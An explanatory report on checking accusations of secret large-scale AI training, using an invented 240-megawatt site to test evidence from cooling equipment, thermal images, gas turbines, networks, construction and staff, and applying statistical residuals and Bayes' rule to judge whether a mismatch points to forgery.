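Few estimates are as good as Omaha's. Epoch AI has been able to check its model against the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly perfect in both. Elsewhere it has compared the model with other references, such as estimates based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data. It more cautiously estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 240 megawatts of IT power, that means about 80% of estimates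 would fall between about 170 and 340 megawatts. Based on manufacturers' specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI has not seen any that large in practice.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's power estimates for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, ranged from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts.

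The largest known error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. An accuser's analysts could make the same mistake in good faith and publish a figure far too high for the accused site, so critics should check the type of equipment before they recount the fans.

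Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans when seen from above, and Epoch AI's model doesn't cover them. Yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Epoch AI expects the design to become less workable as equipment packs more power into the same space. For now, a lack of visible fans doesn't show that a building has no cooling, although 167,000 H100s would probably need several such buildings.

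### Capacity and actual heat

Even a perfect count establishes only how much heat the equipment could remove. The seven towers in Omaha could remove 210.5 megawatts, but Epoch AI puts each building's IT power at only 79 megawatts. Even with cooling and other loads added, that is less than half of what the towers could remove. Some of the surplus probably covers breakdowns and the hottest days of summer. An analyst who assumed that the towers ran at full capacity would credit the building with more than twice its real computing power.

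Photographs don't reveal the difference because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, a satellite image doesn't show how fast a fan is turning. Like a meter reading, a count of cooling towers can therefore refute a claimed training run but not confirm it. If the named site had cooling for 40 megawatts, it would fall short by a factor of seven or eight, far more than any error in Epoch AI's record. Cooling for 340 megawatts would show only that the site could have hosted the run.

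Water bills, high or low, prove little until investigators know what kind of cooling the site has. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules, so the invented site would use 10 to 12 million litres a day if it got rid of all its heat by evaporation. Many factories use that much, and an air-cooled site of the same power would use hardly any. If the accuser's own images show evaporative towers, low water use counts strongly against the accusation.

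The 144,480 gallons a minute in the Omaha permit is the rate at which water circulates through the cooling towers. Only about 1% of the water evaporates on each pass at full load, so reading the figure as consumption would overstate the site's water use about a hundredfold.

American intelligence agencies encountered the gap between cooling capacity and actual use well before AI training became a concern. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, report that cooling towers at sites suspected of making weapons of mass destruction often seemed to give off little heat for their size. Some ran for long periods with their fans off while warm water still circulated. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency paid for measurements at towers on the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, and Aleman and Garrett used them to test a program that calculates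 how much heat a tower gives off from a thermal image of it.

The camera measures the temperature of the air leaving the tower. The program starts with an estimate of the temperature of the water entering the tower, uses the weather and the water flow to calculate the resulting exhaust temperature, and adjusts the estimate until the calculated temperature matches the image. It then calculates the heat from how much the water cooled.

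With the fan on, one unit cooled its water by 3.18°C on average, and the program's average was 3.17°C. Single readings were off by 0.60°C, or about a fifth of the cooling. With the fan off, the water cooled by 0.81°C and the typical error was 0.53°C, so a single reading was close to useless. These tests also used instruments at the towers. A distant camera adds its own errors, and Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009) calculated corrections of about 1 to 9°C for them in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*.

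A thermal image can make a working cooling tower look idle even when the temperature reading is accurate. At another Savannah River tower, the fan was running and the water was losing heat the whole time, but the air came out 1.2°C cooler on average than it went in because the heat was leaving in the water vapour.

The same laboratory has tried estimating heat from ordinary photographs of the visible plume above a cooling tower. Its earlier model captured average discharge but could not accurately predict individual cases (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024). An accusation covering 100 days depends on the average, so such a model would be good enough if investigators had plenty of images.

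### What thermal images show

Clear thermal images of a site are usually scarce. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes how the US Department of Energy watched five nuclear power plants with an early high-resolution thermal satellite, which had a thermal resolution of 20 metres. After about two years it had between 10 and 33 clear images of each plant. At that rate, the 100 days of the alleged run would yield between one and five. Garrett concluded that neither aircraft nor satellites could feasibly watch a plant's cooling continuously. Work on finding secret reactors has met similar limits. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) treats power estimates from thermal satellites as rough, dependent on the weather and open to masking.

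Thermal satellite images have become much sharper. Landsat-8, a public satellite, has thermal pixels 100 metres wide, which can reveal a warm site but not distinguish individual chillers. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, resolves 3.5 metres by day and night. Its owner, the British company SatVu, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that images this sharp can show which chillers and substation units are working, and whether a site has gone live on the date its operator announced. SatVu is selling the service to investors, and some of its language about continuous monitoring in any weather overstates what the technology can do. Clouds block thermal cameras, and the company's promise of up to 20 passes a day depends on a future constellation, according to DataCentreNews UK.

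It is hard to tell from a site's heat what its computers are used for. SatVu's example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A mine of the right size would give off as much heat as the invented training run, and as steadily.

Heat released into the sea is the hardest to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calculates that a 200-megawatt cluster on the seabed would warm the surface by less than 0.3°C, within the range of natural variation, if the current were at least 0.17 metres a second. That is slow for coastal waters. A 340-megawatt cluster would need a current of about 0.28 metres a second to stay below the same limit. A site on land that discharged warm water at the surface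 would be easier to spot, and satellites have followed the plume from a very large South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres. An accuser whose named site lacks cooling towers and chillers might therefore claim that the operator cooled it with seawater, but only if the site is near the coast and has pipes running to the sea.

### The turbines in Memphis

Thermal images are much better at showing whether a hot machine is on, and in Memphis they contradicted a public official on that point. In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build "the world's largest supercomputer" in the city, and xAI soon began installing gas turbines to power it. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit that represented opponents of the turbines, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. In August 2024 the centre asked the county health department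 for the turbines' permits, and the department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, and photographs taken from a plane on 9 April showed 35.

Days later the mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the turbines were running. The photographs couldn't show whether he was right, because an idle turbine looks much like a working one in daylight. On 24 April the Southern Environmental Law Center sent up another plane, this time to take thermal images, and counted more than 30 turbines in operation. Its press release two weeks later, *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025), reported that nearly all of the 35 had been running.

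The centre was a party to the dispute. It took the thermal images some days after the mayor spoke, so they can't prove how many turbines were running when he made the claim. But the count was more than double his figure, and it came the day before a public hearing on the permit. After the centre threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines that had no permit, and in July the county approved 15. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The county had maintained all along that the turbines didn't need a permit, a legal question that thermal images can't settle.

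xAI then built a second data centre nearby and parked 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In late January 2026 a journalist from Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew a drone with a thermal camera over them. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 turbines without permits were running, while public records showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 since at least November. Both numbers can be right. An image captures only what is hot at that moment, so it gives a minimum for the number of machines in use over a longer period.

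In the invented case, this kind of evidence would test the accuser's reply that a site with 40 megawatts from the grid made up the rest with its own turbines. Documents the centre obtained about xAI's plans in 2025 put the output of up to 90 turbines at 1.56 gigawatts, or about 17 megawatts each. The invented site would need 15 or more turbines of that size running day and night, and their exhaust is far hotter than the air from a cooling tower. Investigators might not be able to take such pictures, however. Opponents of xAI could hire a plane, but the accused state could close its airspace, and investigators would then have to wait for a satellite and a clear sky.

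### Below 10 megawatts

Cooling equipment also helps investigators find undeclared data centres, but only large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 megawatts, roughly the load of 10,000 H100s. They rely on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tried to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The method is therefore untested between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, the ordinary buildings that a program flags by mistake.

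Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But there is good reason to expect a limit of about this size, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres and needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

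At 1 megawatt, operators use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

These sizes matter when investigators are searching for an unknown site. Once an accuser has named a building, investigators can count its chillers and compare them with the alleged load, even if the chillers look ordinary. The invented site is about 30 times above the limit, so its accuser could hardly say that the cooling was too small to notice. Deliberate concealment might raise the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceivably hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

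An accuser could make better use of the limits of satellite detection by alleging a run spread over several sites instead of one. If each site held 5,000 H100s, as in Scher and Thiergart's scenario, it would draw 9 or 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite searches to begin failing at about that level, so the absence of conspicuous cooling would then be only weak evidence against the accusation.

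## Networking, construction and staff

A site with 167,000 H100s needs a fast internal network, finished halls and staff as well as electricity. These needs are much harder to work out from the number of chips than electricity demand is, because engineers choose how much network to buy, contractors build at very different speeds, and companies count their staff in different ways. Comparing totals for networking, construction and staff therefore catches only crude forgeries, but checking design limits, dates and names can catch better ones.

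### Why training chips need a network

The largest models don't fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers divide the work among chips in several ways at once. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, describe the usual combination. The eight chips in a server share the arithmetic for each model layer and exchange partial results several times per layer (tensor parallelism). Different servers hold different layers and pass their output along (pipeline parallelism). Larger groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, process different examples, and then add up the adjustments they calculate (data parallelism).

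Engineers keep the heaviest traffic inside the server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes a second. Links between servers carry tens of gigabytes a second, according to *Agora* (2026). Every chip has to wait for the slowest exchange before the next step can begin. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), one step can involve many millions of transfers, and a single late one can leave chips idle. Araujo, Chow and colleagues, in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe the start of one such job on 75,000 accelerators, almost half as many as in the invented run.

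### Switches and optical modules

Data travels between servers through switches, which forward it from one port to another. The standard network for AI clusters is the fat tree, in which switches are arranged in tiers and each tier can carry as much traffic as the one below. With three tiers, each chip needs three links and five switch ports, according to *RailX* (2025). The link from the chip to the bottom tier uses one switch port, and each of the two links between tiers uses two, one at each end.

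At five ports per chip, a network of 64-port switches needs 78 switches per 1,000 accelerators. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a matching total of 5,120 switches for 65,536 chips. A two-tier network uses three ports per chip, or 47 switches per 1,000, but it reaches fewer chips. Switches with more ports also reduce the number needed. xAI's Colossus is the closest real match to the accused site. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet to enable the world's largest AI supercomputer* reports that Colossus was due to grow from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-class chips and that xAI chose Nvidia's SN5600 switch for it. The SN5600 has 128 ports at the speed of an H100's network card.

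| Network design | Switches per 1,000 accelerators | Switches for 167,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiers, eight chips sharing a connection | 12 | 2,000 |
| Three tiers of 128-port switches | 39 | 6,500 |
| Two tiers, as in DeepSeek-V3's cluster | 47 | 7,800 |
| Three tiers of 64-port switches | 78 | 13,000 |
| Four tiers of 64-port switches | 109 | 18,000 |

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes the earlier DeepSeek cluster in the first row, which joined 10,000 older A100 chips with two networks of 60 switches each. Legitimate designs for the same number of chips can therefore differ by a factor of nine. Patel and Nishball say that nobody builds a full fat tree for a very large cluster, because the top tier costs too much. Companies instead build fast "islands" and join them with slower links. In one Meta design for up to 32,000 chips, traffic between islands moved at a seventh of the speed of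 traffic within them.

Counts of optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for the longer cables, are even less useful. A three-tier network built entirely with fibre needs six modules per chip, one at each end of three links, or about a million for the invented site. Using copper for the cable between the chip and its first switch removes two of the six. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) prices an alternative for 65,536 network cards that splits each card's connection into eight slower ones. That network needs fewer switches than the three-tier version but 32 modules per card, which would be more than five million at the invented site. A research design called *Opus* (2026) replaces the tiers of switches with optical switches and needs little more than one module per chip. An investigator would need to know the modules' speed and the network design to interpret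 a customs record of them.

Electricity meters don't help narrow the range either. Patel and Nishball put the draw of a 64-port switch full of optical modules at up to 1.5 kilowatts. At that rate, the largest network in the table would draw about 27 megawatts and the smallest about 3. The difference is a tenth of the site's IT power, which is less than the gap between the servers' rated and measured draw.

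A given network design does, however, strictly limit the number of chips. Three tiers of 64-port switches cannot connect more than 65,536 chips at full speed, because each top-tier switch has 64 ports and each port serves a group of 1,024 chips. If the accuser publishes a diagram showing all 167,000 H100s in one such network, the diagram is wrong, whatever the site contains. An invoice for 2,000 of these switches would be nearly as hard to reconcile with that many chips. H100 servers normally have a network card for every chip, and the switches have only 128,000 ports between them, so almost a quarter of the chips would have no port unless the accused state shared connections, as DeepSeek did.

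Network links also fail often enough to leave a record. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each link between a chip and its first switch lasted five years on average, one would fail every 26 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. With 167,000 chips, one would fail every 16 minutes, or about 9,000 in 100 days. An operations log that shows 167,000 accelerators drawing a steady 240 megawatts, with no repairs and no dips, would look unlike a log from any real cluster. OpenAI has since developed a protocol that routes data around broken links, so its technicians can postpone many repairs, but the switches still report the failures, sometimes several a minute.

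### Training spread over several sites

Data parallelism is the easiest form of parallelism to use across distant sites, because the copies of the model exchange results only once per batch of examples. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

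Epoch AI then considers a much larger run, of 10 gigawatts, spread over 23 American sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process. Signals need only 24 milliseconds to cover the distance, so the harder problem is the volume of data. Sending it in under a quarter of a second would take a connection of six petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. But the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, so cost would not stop a state from dividing a run among several large sites. The dedicated fibre would, however, leave traces, such as trenches, permits and long-distance equipment at both ends of every link.

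A state that wanted to avoid digging trenches for cables between its sites could make the sites communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then merges its changes with those from the other sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a newer version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Average accuracy on benchmarks was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for the conventional method.

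That model is tiny compared with any model a state would use 10^27 operations to train, and the method becomes less efficient as sites are added. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight lowers model quality as much as losing a third of the computation. If that trend held, 34 sites of 5,000 chips would produce a model about as good as a single site could train with half the operations, though the accuser's chip count would stay the same.

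Research published this autumn is similarly mixed. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the training time, but the model scored 34.7 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, against 28.2 for one trained in a single place. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, reports that its method had lower error and sent less data than the other decentralised methods it was compared with. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that three American nuclear weapons laboratories have jointly continued the training of existing models with up to 70 billion parameters, and have since moved the system to classified machines.

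Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. As of December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest such runs at up to 6 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the frontier, and their scale had been growing about twentyfold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run today would be near 10^25 operations, about an eightieth of the alleged run. Engineers know how to train across a handful of large sites on dedicated fibre, but an accusation that hundreds of small sites trained a model over the internet would describe something with no precedent anywhere near the alleged scale.

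This also weakens the network check at a single named site. If separate regions can train one model over modest links, so can separate halls on one campus. Patel and Nishball mention a major company that already uses its ordinary Ethernet network to connect groups of chips that have fast internal links. Investigators who found no high-speed connection between halls could not conclude that the run was impossible. They should look inside each hall, because every method above still relies on fast links within each group of chips.

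### Cost and building time

Epoch AI currently estimates that a large AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. A 240-megawatt data centre would therefore have cost the accused state about $9.1 billion, including $6.2 billion for servers and networking. Patel and Nishball estimated in 2024 that the servers for a 100,000-chip cluster cost more than $4 billion, which scales to a similar figure of at least $6.7 billion for 167,000 chips.

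Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every kind of chip, so its estimate varies with the hardware, from about $5 billion for a site with B200s to $13 billion for one with Huawei's Ascend chips. Real prices vary further with discounts, smugglers' margins and local wages. The check can still expose a forged budget that is far too low. If the accuser released a secret budget of $400 million for the whole project, even the lowest estimate would be more than ten times as much. A budget of $9 billion would be believable, but it would show only that whoever wrote it knew typical prices.

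Construction time is a better test, because the work happens outdoors over many months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that its sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power, though some of those dates are forecasts. The invented site is about a third of that size. At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's computers were running less than a year after construction began, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Arrington (2025), but only one of the eight buildings was ready then. The accused state would have needed the equivalent of slightly more than two of those buildings.

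A new site of this size should therefore have been under construction for roughly a year before the first day of the run, and possibly for much longer. Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme, publishes free and frequent images sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Epoch AI uses them to estimate when construction started, when the roofs went on and when the work finished. Closer images should show the cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. If the named site was a bare field four months before the alleged start, the accusation fails, because the data centre could not plausibly have been built in time.

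The test is weaker if the accused state converted an existing building. xAI turned an old factory in Memphis into Colossus and had 100,000 accelerators there within months of the project's announcement. An investigator looking for land clearing would have found none, and would need to date the chillers, generators and substation instead, since few factories already have enough of them. Getting electricity can also take longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, which is one reason companies bring in their own turbines.

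Permits are weaker evidence than images of finished work because they describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so someone who relied on the permits would have expected buildings that did not yet exist.

### How many people it takes

Construction crews build the site, technicians run it and researchers train the model. The sizes of these three groups have little to do with one another.

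Builders are the largest group and the easiest to estimate. Quartz (2026) reports a peak of 4,000 at Abilene and about 5,000 at Meta's site in Louisiana. Epoch AI's figures imply nearly 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene when it is complete, and Airswift's *8 data center projects in the U.S. creating job opportunities*, a recruiter's article, lists the Louisiana site at two gigawatts. The projects therefore needed 3.4 and 2.5 builders per megawatt, respectively. At those rates, the accused site would have had between 700 and 1,200 builders at its busiest. One contractor's records would show only some of them. Construction Digest quotes a peak of about 1,800 workers at Abilene for the electrical contractor Rosendin alone.

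Companies and officials often publish job numbers to win support, and some are much larger. *OpenAI, Oracle Add 4.5 GW to Stargate AI Data Center Buildout* (Bowden, 2025) cites a forecast of more than 100,000 jobs for about five gigawatts, or about 20 per megawatt. That figure combines construction and operations jobs and is about six times the rate at Abilene's peak.

The number of permanent staff varies far more. Abilene's developers guaranteed the city 57 jobs, but Advisor Perspectives (2025) points out that this is a contractual minimum and that the local development agency expects 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone. Oracle (2026), which has an interest in a high figure, says its AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people as operations grow. Meta expects about 500 in Louisiana.

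Scaling by power would give the accused site about 15 permanent staff based on the guarantee at Abilene, about 80 based on Meta's plan, and nearly 300 based on Oracle's figure applied to Abilene. These estimates differ twentyfold partly because the sources don't all count the same workers. Microsoft reported 325 employees across all its Texas data centres, but its forecast of 791 for the end of 2026 includes contractors. Staff numbers also don't rise in proportion to power. Lightcast (2026), a labour-market research company, puts permanent staff at data centres generally at 50 to 400. The accused site could therefore have 60 employees whether it drew 30 megawatts or 300.

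Researchers are the smallest group, and their number depends least on the size of the hardware. Douillard names ten leads and core contributors to *Decoupled DiLoCo*, plus two people for operational support and a dozen advisers. They relied on software and chips that many others at Google had built, so the list leaves out much of the labour involved. Araujo and colleagues say that very small teams have to manage the networks of several supercomputers, each with thousands of switches. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek used a network of just over 2,000 accelerators for V3. The invented run has about 80 times as many, but the developer would not need 80 times as many researchers, because most model design work is the same for a small cluster and a large one.

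Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI, and expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project might then need only a few dozen people who knew what the computers were doing, so a low count of researchers would not be grounds for suspecting a forgery.

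### People as witnesses

Headcount is almost useless for detecting forged evidence. If the accuser published a payroll of 60 technicians, no defender could show that 60 was too many or too few. The names on the payroll would be very useful, though, because each person should have an address, a work history and a phone that can be checked.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to check what states do with large numbers of AI chips. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and well precedented, whereas most of the technical methods still need years of development. But how well whistleblower programmes and interviews work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

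What witnesses could confirm depends on their jobs. An electrician could describe the size of the substation and say when the crew finished it, but probably wouldn't know what the building was for. A technician could say whether the racks held H100s and whether the chips were busy in the weeks in question. Only someone close to the training could say that the computers were training a large model rather than serving customers. So a hundred builders could confirm that a data centre exists without supporting the charge of secret training, and a single researcher's account would need support from people who had seen the machines.

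Insiders sometimes come forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that more than 90% of the whistleblowers in its sample were insiders, and that about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. Four of the 30 received death threats. Because the sample includes only people who spoke up, it doesn't show how many others knew and stayed silent. At a site in a repressive state, silence from the workforce would be weak evidence that nothing happened.

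The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, as Scher notes. In the invented case, inspectors with access could question technicians separately about details a forger would have little reason to work out in advance, such as which hall opened first, what broke most often and who delivered the spare parts. If the run took place, people who had never met should give answers that match one another and the equipment on site. The accused government could coach its employees, but it would have less control over foreign suppliers or a contractor's former workers who have moved abroad.

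Rewards make testimony harder to judge. Scher suggests modelling them on an American programme for reporting financial crimes, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected. He also suggests possibly offering asylum to the informant's family. These incentives could bring out a real witness to a secret run, but they would also give other people a reason to lie, and an accuser that was already forging documents could recruit someone to vouch for them. One anonymous defector is therefore much weaker evidence than a list of names that others can check.

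An accuser forging evidence would do best to name no staff. If it made up 80 technicians, investigators would find no neighbours, former employers or tax records for them. If it copied names from a real data centre, those people could say where they had actually been working. Even if it left the names out, it would have to explain why no one could be found to describe a site that took about a thousand people to build.

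## When a mismatch points to forgery

Investigators would catch an accuser who overstated the site's electricity use tenfold, but would probably miss a tenfold overstatement of its staff. They therefore need a separate limit for each pair of channels, beyond which a gap counts as suspicious. They also need to know how strongly a suspicious gap indicates forgery, because analysts sometimes misread honest sites.

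### Measuring the gap

The residual measures the gap between what investigators observe in one channel and what the other channels lead them to predict:

- residual = ln(observed ÷ predicted)

The natural logarithm, ln, puts errors in both directions on the same scale. An observation at half the prediction gives −0.69, one at double gives +0.69, and perfect agreement gives zero. In the invented case, the predicted IT power is 240 megawatts, based on the accuser's delivery records for 167,000 H100s. If an analyst estimates 150 megawatts by counting the fans at the site, the residual is ln(150 ÷ 240), or −0.47.

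Whether −0.47 is suspicious depends on how far honest estimates usually stray. Epoch AI's estimates are off by no more than a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. The natural logarithm of 1.4 is 0.336, so the standard deviation is about 0.336/1.28, or 0.26. About 95% of residuals then lie within 1.96 standard deviations, which is 0.51, or a factor of 1.7. An honest estimate would miss by more than that only one time in 20, the 5% significance level. For the invented site, the limits are about 143 and 400 megawatts, so the estimate of 150 just passes.

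By the same calculation, a staff count can reveal little. If, for illustration, 80% of honest sites have a headcount within a factor of five of the prediction, the standard deviation is 1.26 and the limit is a factor of about 12. If investigators expected 80 permanent staff, any number from 7 to 940 would pass.

Nuclear inspectors already use a similar test. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's books and the amount its operators find when they take stock. In plants that process powders or liquids, the agency expects a difference and checks whether measurement uncertainty could explain it before suspecting diversion. In places that hold countable items, such as a reactor's fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero. Any other result needs investigating,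 though the cause may only be a bookkeeping mistake.

Chips can be counted, so two complete lists of the same chips should match exactly. Power has to be measured, as nuclear material in powder form does, so some error is expected. In nuclear accounting, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 1% at plutonium reprocessing plants and 25% at separate stores of nuclear waste. A cooling estimate is about as precise as the accounting for waste stores.

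The bell curve describes ordinary measurement error but not blunders. Epoch AI misread the condensers at Fairwater and got about four times the 369 megawatts of IT power that its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives for the one building in operation. That error is more than five standard deviations, which would occur about once in ten million estimates if all errors followed the bell curve.

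### Combining uncertain estimates

The limit of 1.7 assumes that the prediction is exact. If both sides are estimates, the squares of their standard deviations add up. Two estimates with a standard deviation of 0.26 each give a combined standard deviation of 0.37 and a limit of 2.1. If the prediction comes from a known number of chips of a known model, its standard deviation might be only 0.1, and the limit hardly rises. The combined uncertainty depends mostly on the looser estimate, so refining an electricity figure does little to improve a comparison with a much looser estimate from payroll.

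Under this rule, an accuser that doesn't name the chips gets nearly twice as much room for error. Suppose it states only the number of operations and the dates. Utilisation might then be 20 to 43%, and the hardware might need 0.7 to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If each of those ranges covers 80% of honest cases, the combined standard deviation is 0.58 and the limit is a factor of 3.1. The middle of the ranges still predicts about 240 megawatts, but a cooling estimate of 80 megawatts would now pass.

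Independent estimates of the same quantity have the opposite effect, because their errors partly cancel. Averaging two equally good estimates lowers the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.19 and the limit from 1.7 to 1.4, and averaging four lowers the limit to 1.3. The 150-megawatt estimate from the fan count passed on its own, but if a second, independent estimate of the site's power also came to 150 megawatts, the two together would fail.

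xAI's second data centre in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows from the first land clearing, shows three channels in agreement. A stock-market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed chips whose servers would draw about 830 megawatts by June 2026, or 946 megawatts of IT power after Epoch AI's usual allowance for other equipment. The cooling equipment could support about 850 and the gas turbines about 900. The largest residual is only 0.11. However, Epoch AI cites the filing in the same entry, so its analysts probably knew the company's numbers when they interpreted the images. Agreement would be more convincing if each analyst had worked without seeing the others' results.

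Two reports that rely on the same source count as one report. The Federation of American Scientists study of data centres draws on Epoch AI's database, which the study's author helped to build, so citing both organisations for a site's power adds no information. Similarly, Epoch AI doesn't use its figures for how many chips xAI owns to estimate what xAI's data centres contain, because those figures come from its analysis of the same data centres.

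Mistaking copies for independent estimates makes the test too strict. If four newspapers repeat one analyst's wrong figure, lowering the limit from 1.7 to 1.3 would seem justified, but it should stay at 1.7. An accuser could cause the same error by leaking one invented number to several outlets. Before averaging estimates, investigators need to trace each one to the image, meter, permit or person it came from.

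### From a mismatch to a probability

A residual beyond the limit makes ordinary measurement error an unlikely explanation. The probability of forgery also depends on how plausible forgery was beforehand and on how often analysts find mismatches at honest sites. Bayes' rule combines the three:

- odds of forgery after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio
- likelihood ratio = chance of a mismatch if the evidence is forged ÷ chance of a mismatch if it is genuine

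Suppose that investigators give a 10% chance that the accuser's evidence is forged. If it is forged, they have an 80% chance of finding a mismatch. If it is genuine, they have a 5% chance of reporting one because they misread the site. For a yes-or-no finding like this, *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) gives the likelihood ratio as (1 − miss rate) ÷ false alarm rate, which here is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. A reported mismatch therefore raises the odds of forgery from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of about 64%.

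Suppose investigators check the evidence behind 1,000 accusations, and it is forged in 100 of them. They find a mismatch in 80 of the forged cases and wrongly report one in 45 of the 900 genuine cases. Of the 125 reported mismatches, 80 involve forged evidence.

The figure is 64%, though many people would expect 95% because the analysts are wrong only 5% of the time. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) call this mistake the false positive fallacy in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. In one of their examples, police pick a suspect out of a large DNA search, with odds of 1 to 1,000 that he is the right man, and the laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1% of cases. If it reports a match for this suspect, the chance that the match is real is less than one in ten.

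Their work also explains why a very large mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems. If the accused site's real load is 40 megawatts, the residual against 240 is almost seven standard deviations, which ordinary measurement error would produce less than once in 100 billion estimates. But the analysts may have misidentified the cooling equipment or photographed the wrong building. If they make such mistakes at 5% of honest sites, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, even if every forgery produces a mismatch. With the same 10% starting point, the probability of forgery would be at most 69%. A very large gap is stronger evidence than a moderate one only to the extent that very large errors are rarer than moderate ones, and Fairwater shows that careful people can make a fourfold error.

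| Chance that analysts report a mismatch at an honest site | Forgery 1% likely beforehand | 10% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 94% |
| 10% | 7% | 47% | 89% |

The table still assumes an 80% chance of catching a forgery. Its bottom row roughly corresponds to a limit of 1.7, at which measurement error would flag 5% of honest sites, on top of the 5% that analysts misread. Raising the limit to three standard deviations, a factor of 2.2, would cut the share flagged because of measurement error to 0.3% but would not reduce misreading.

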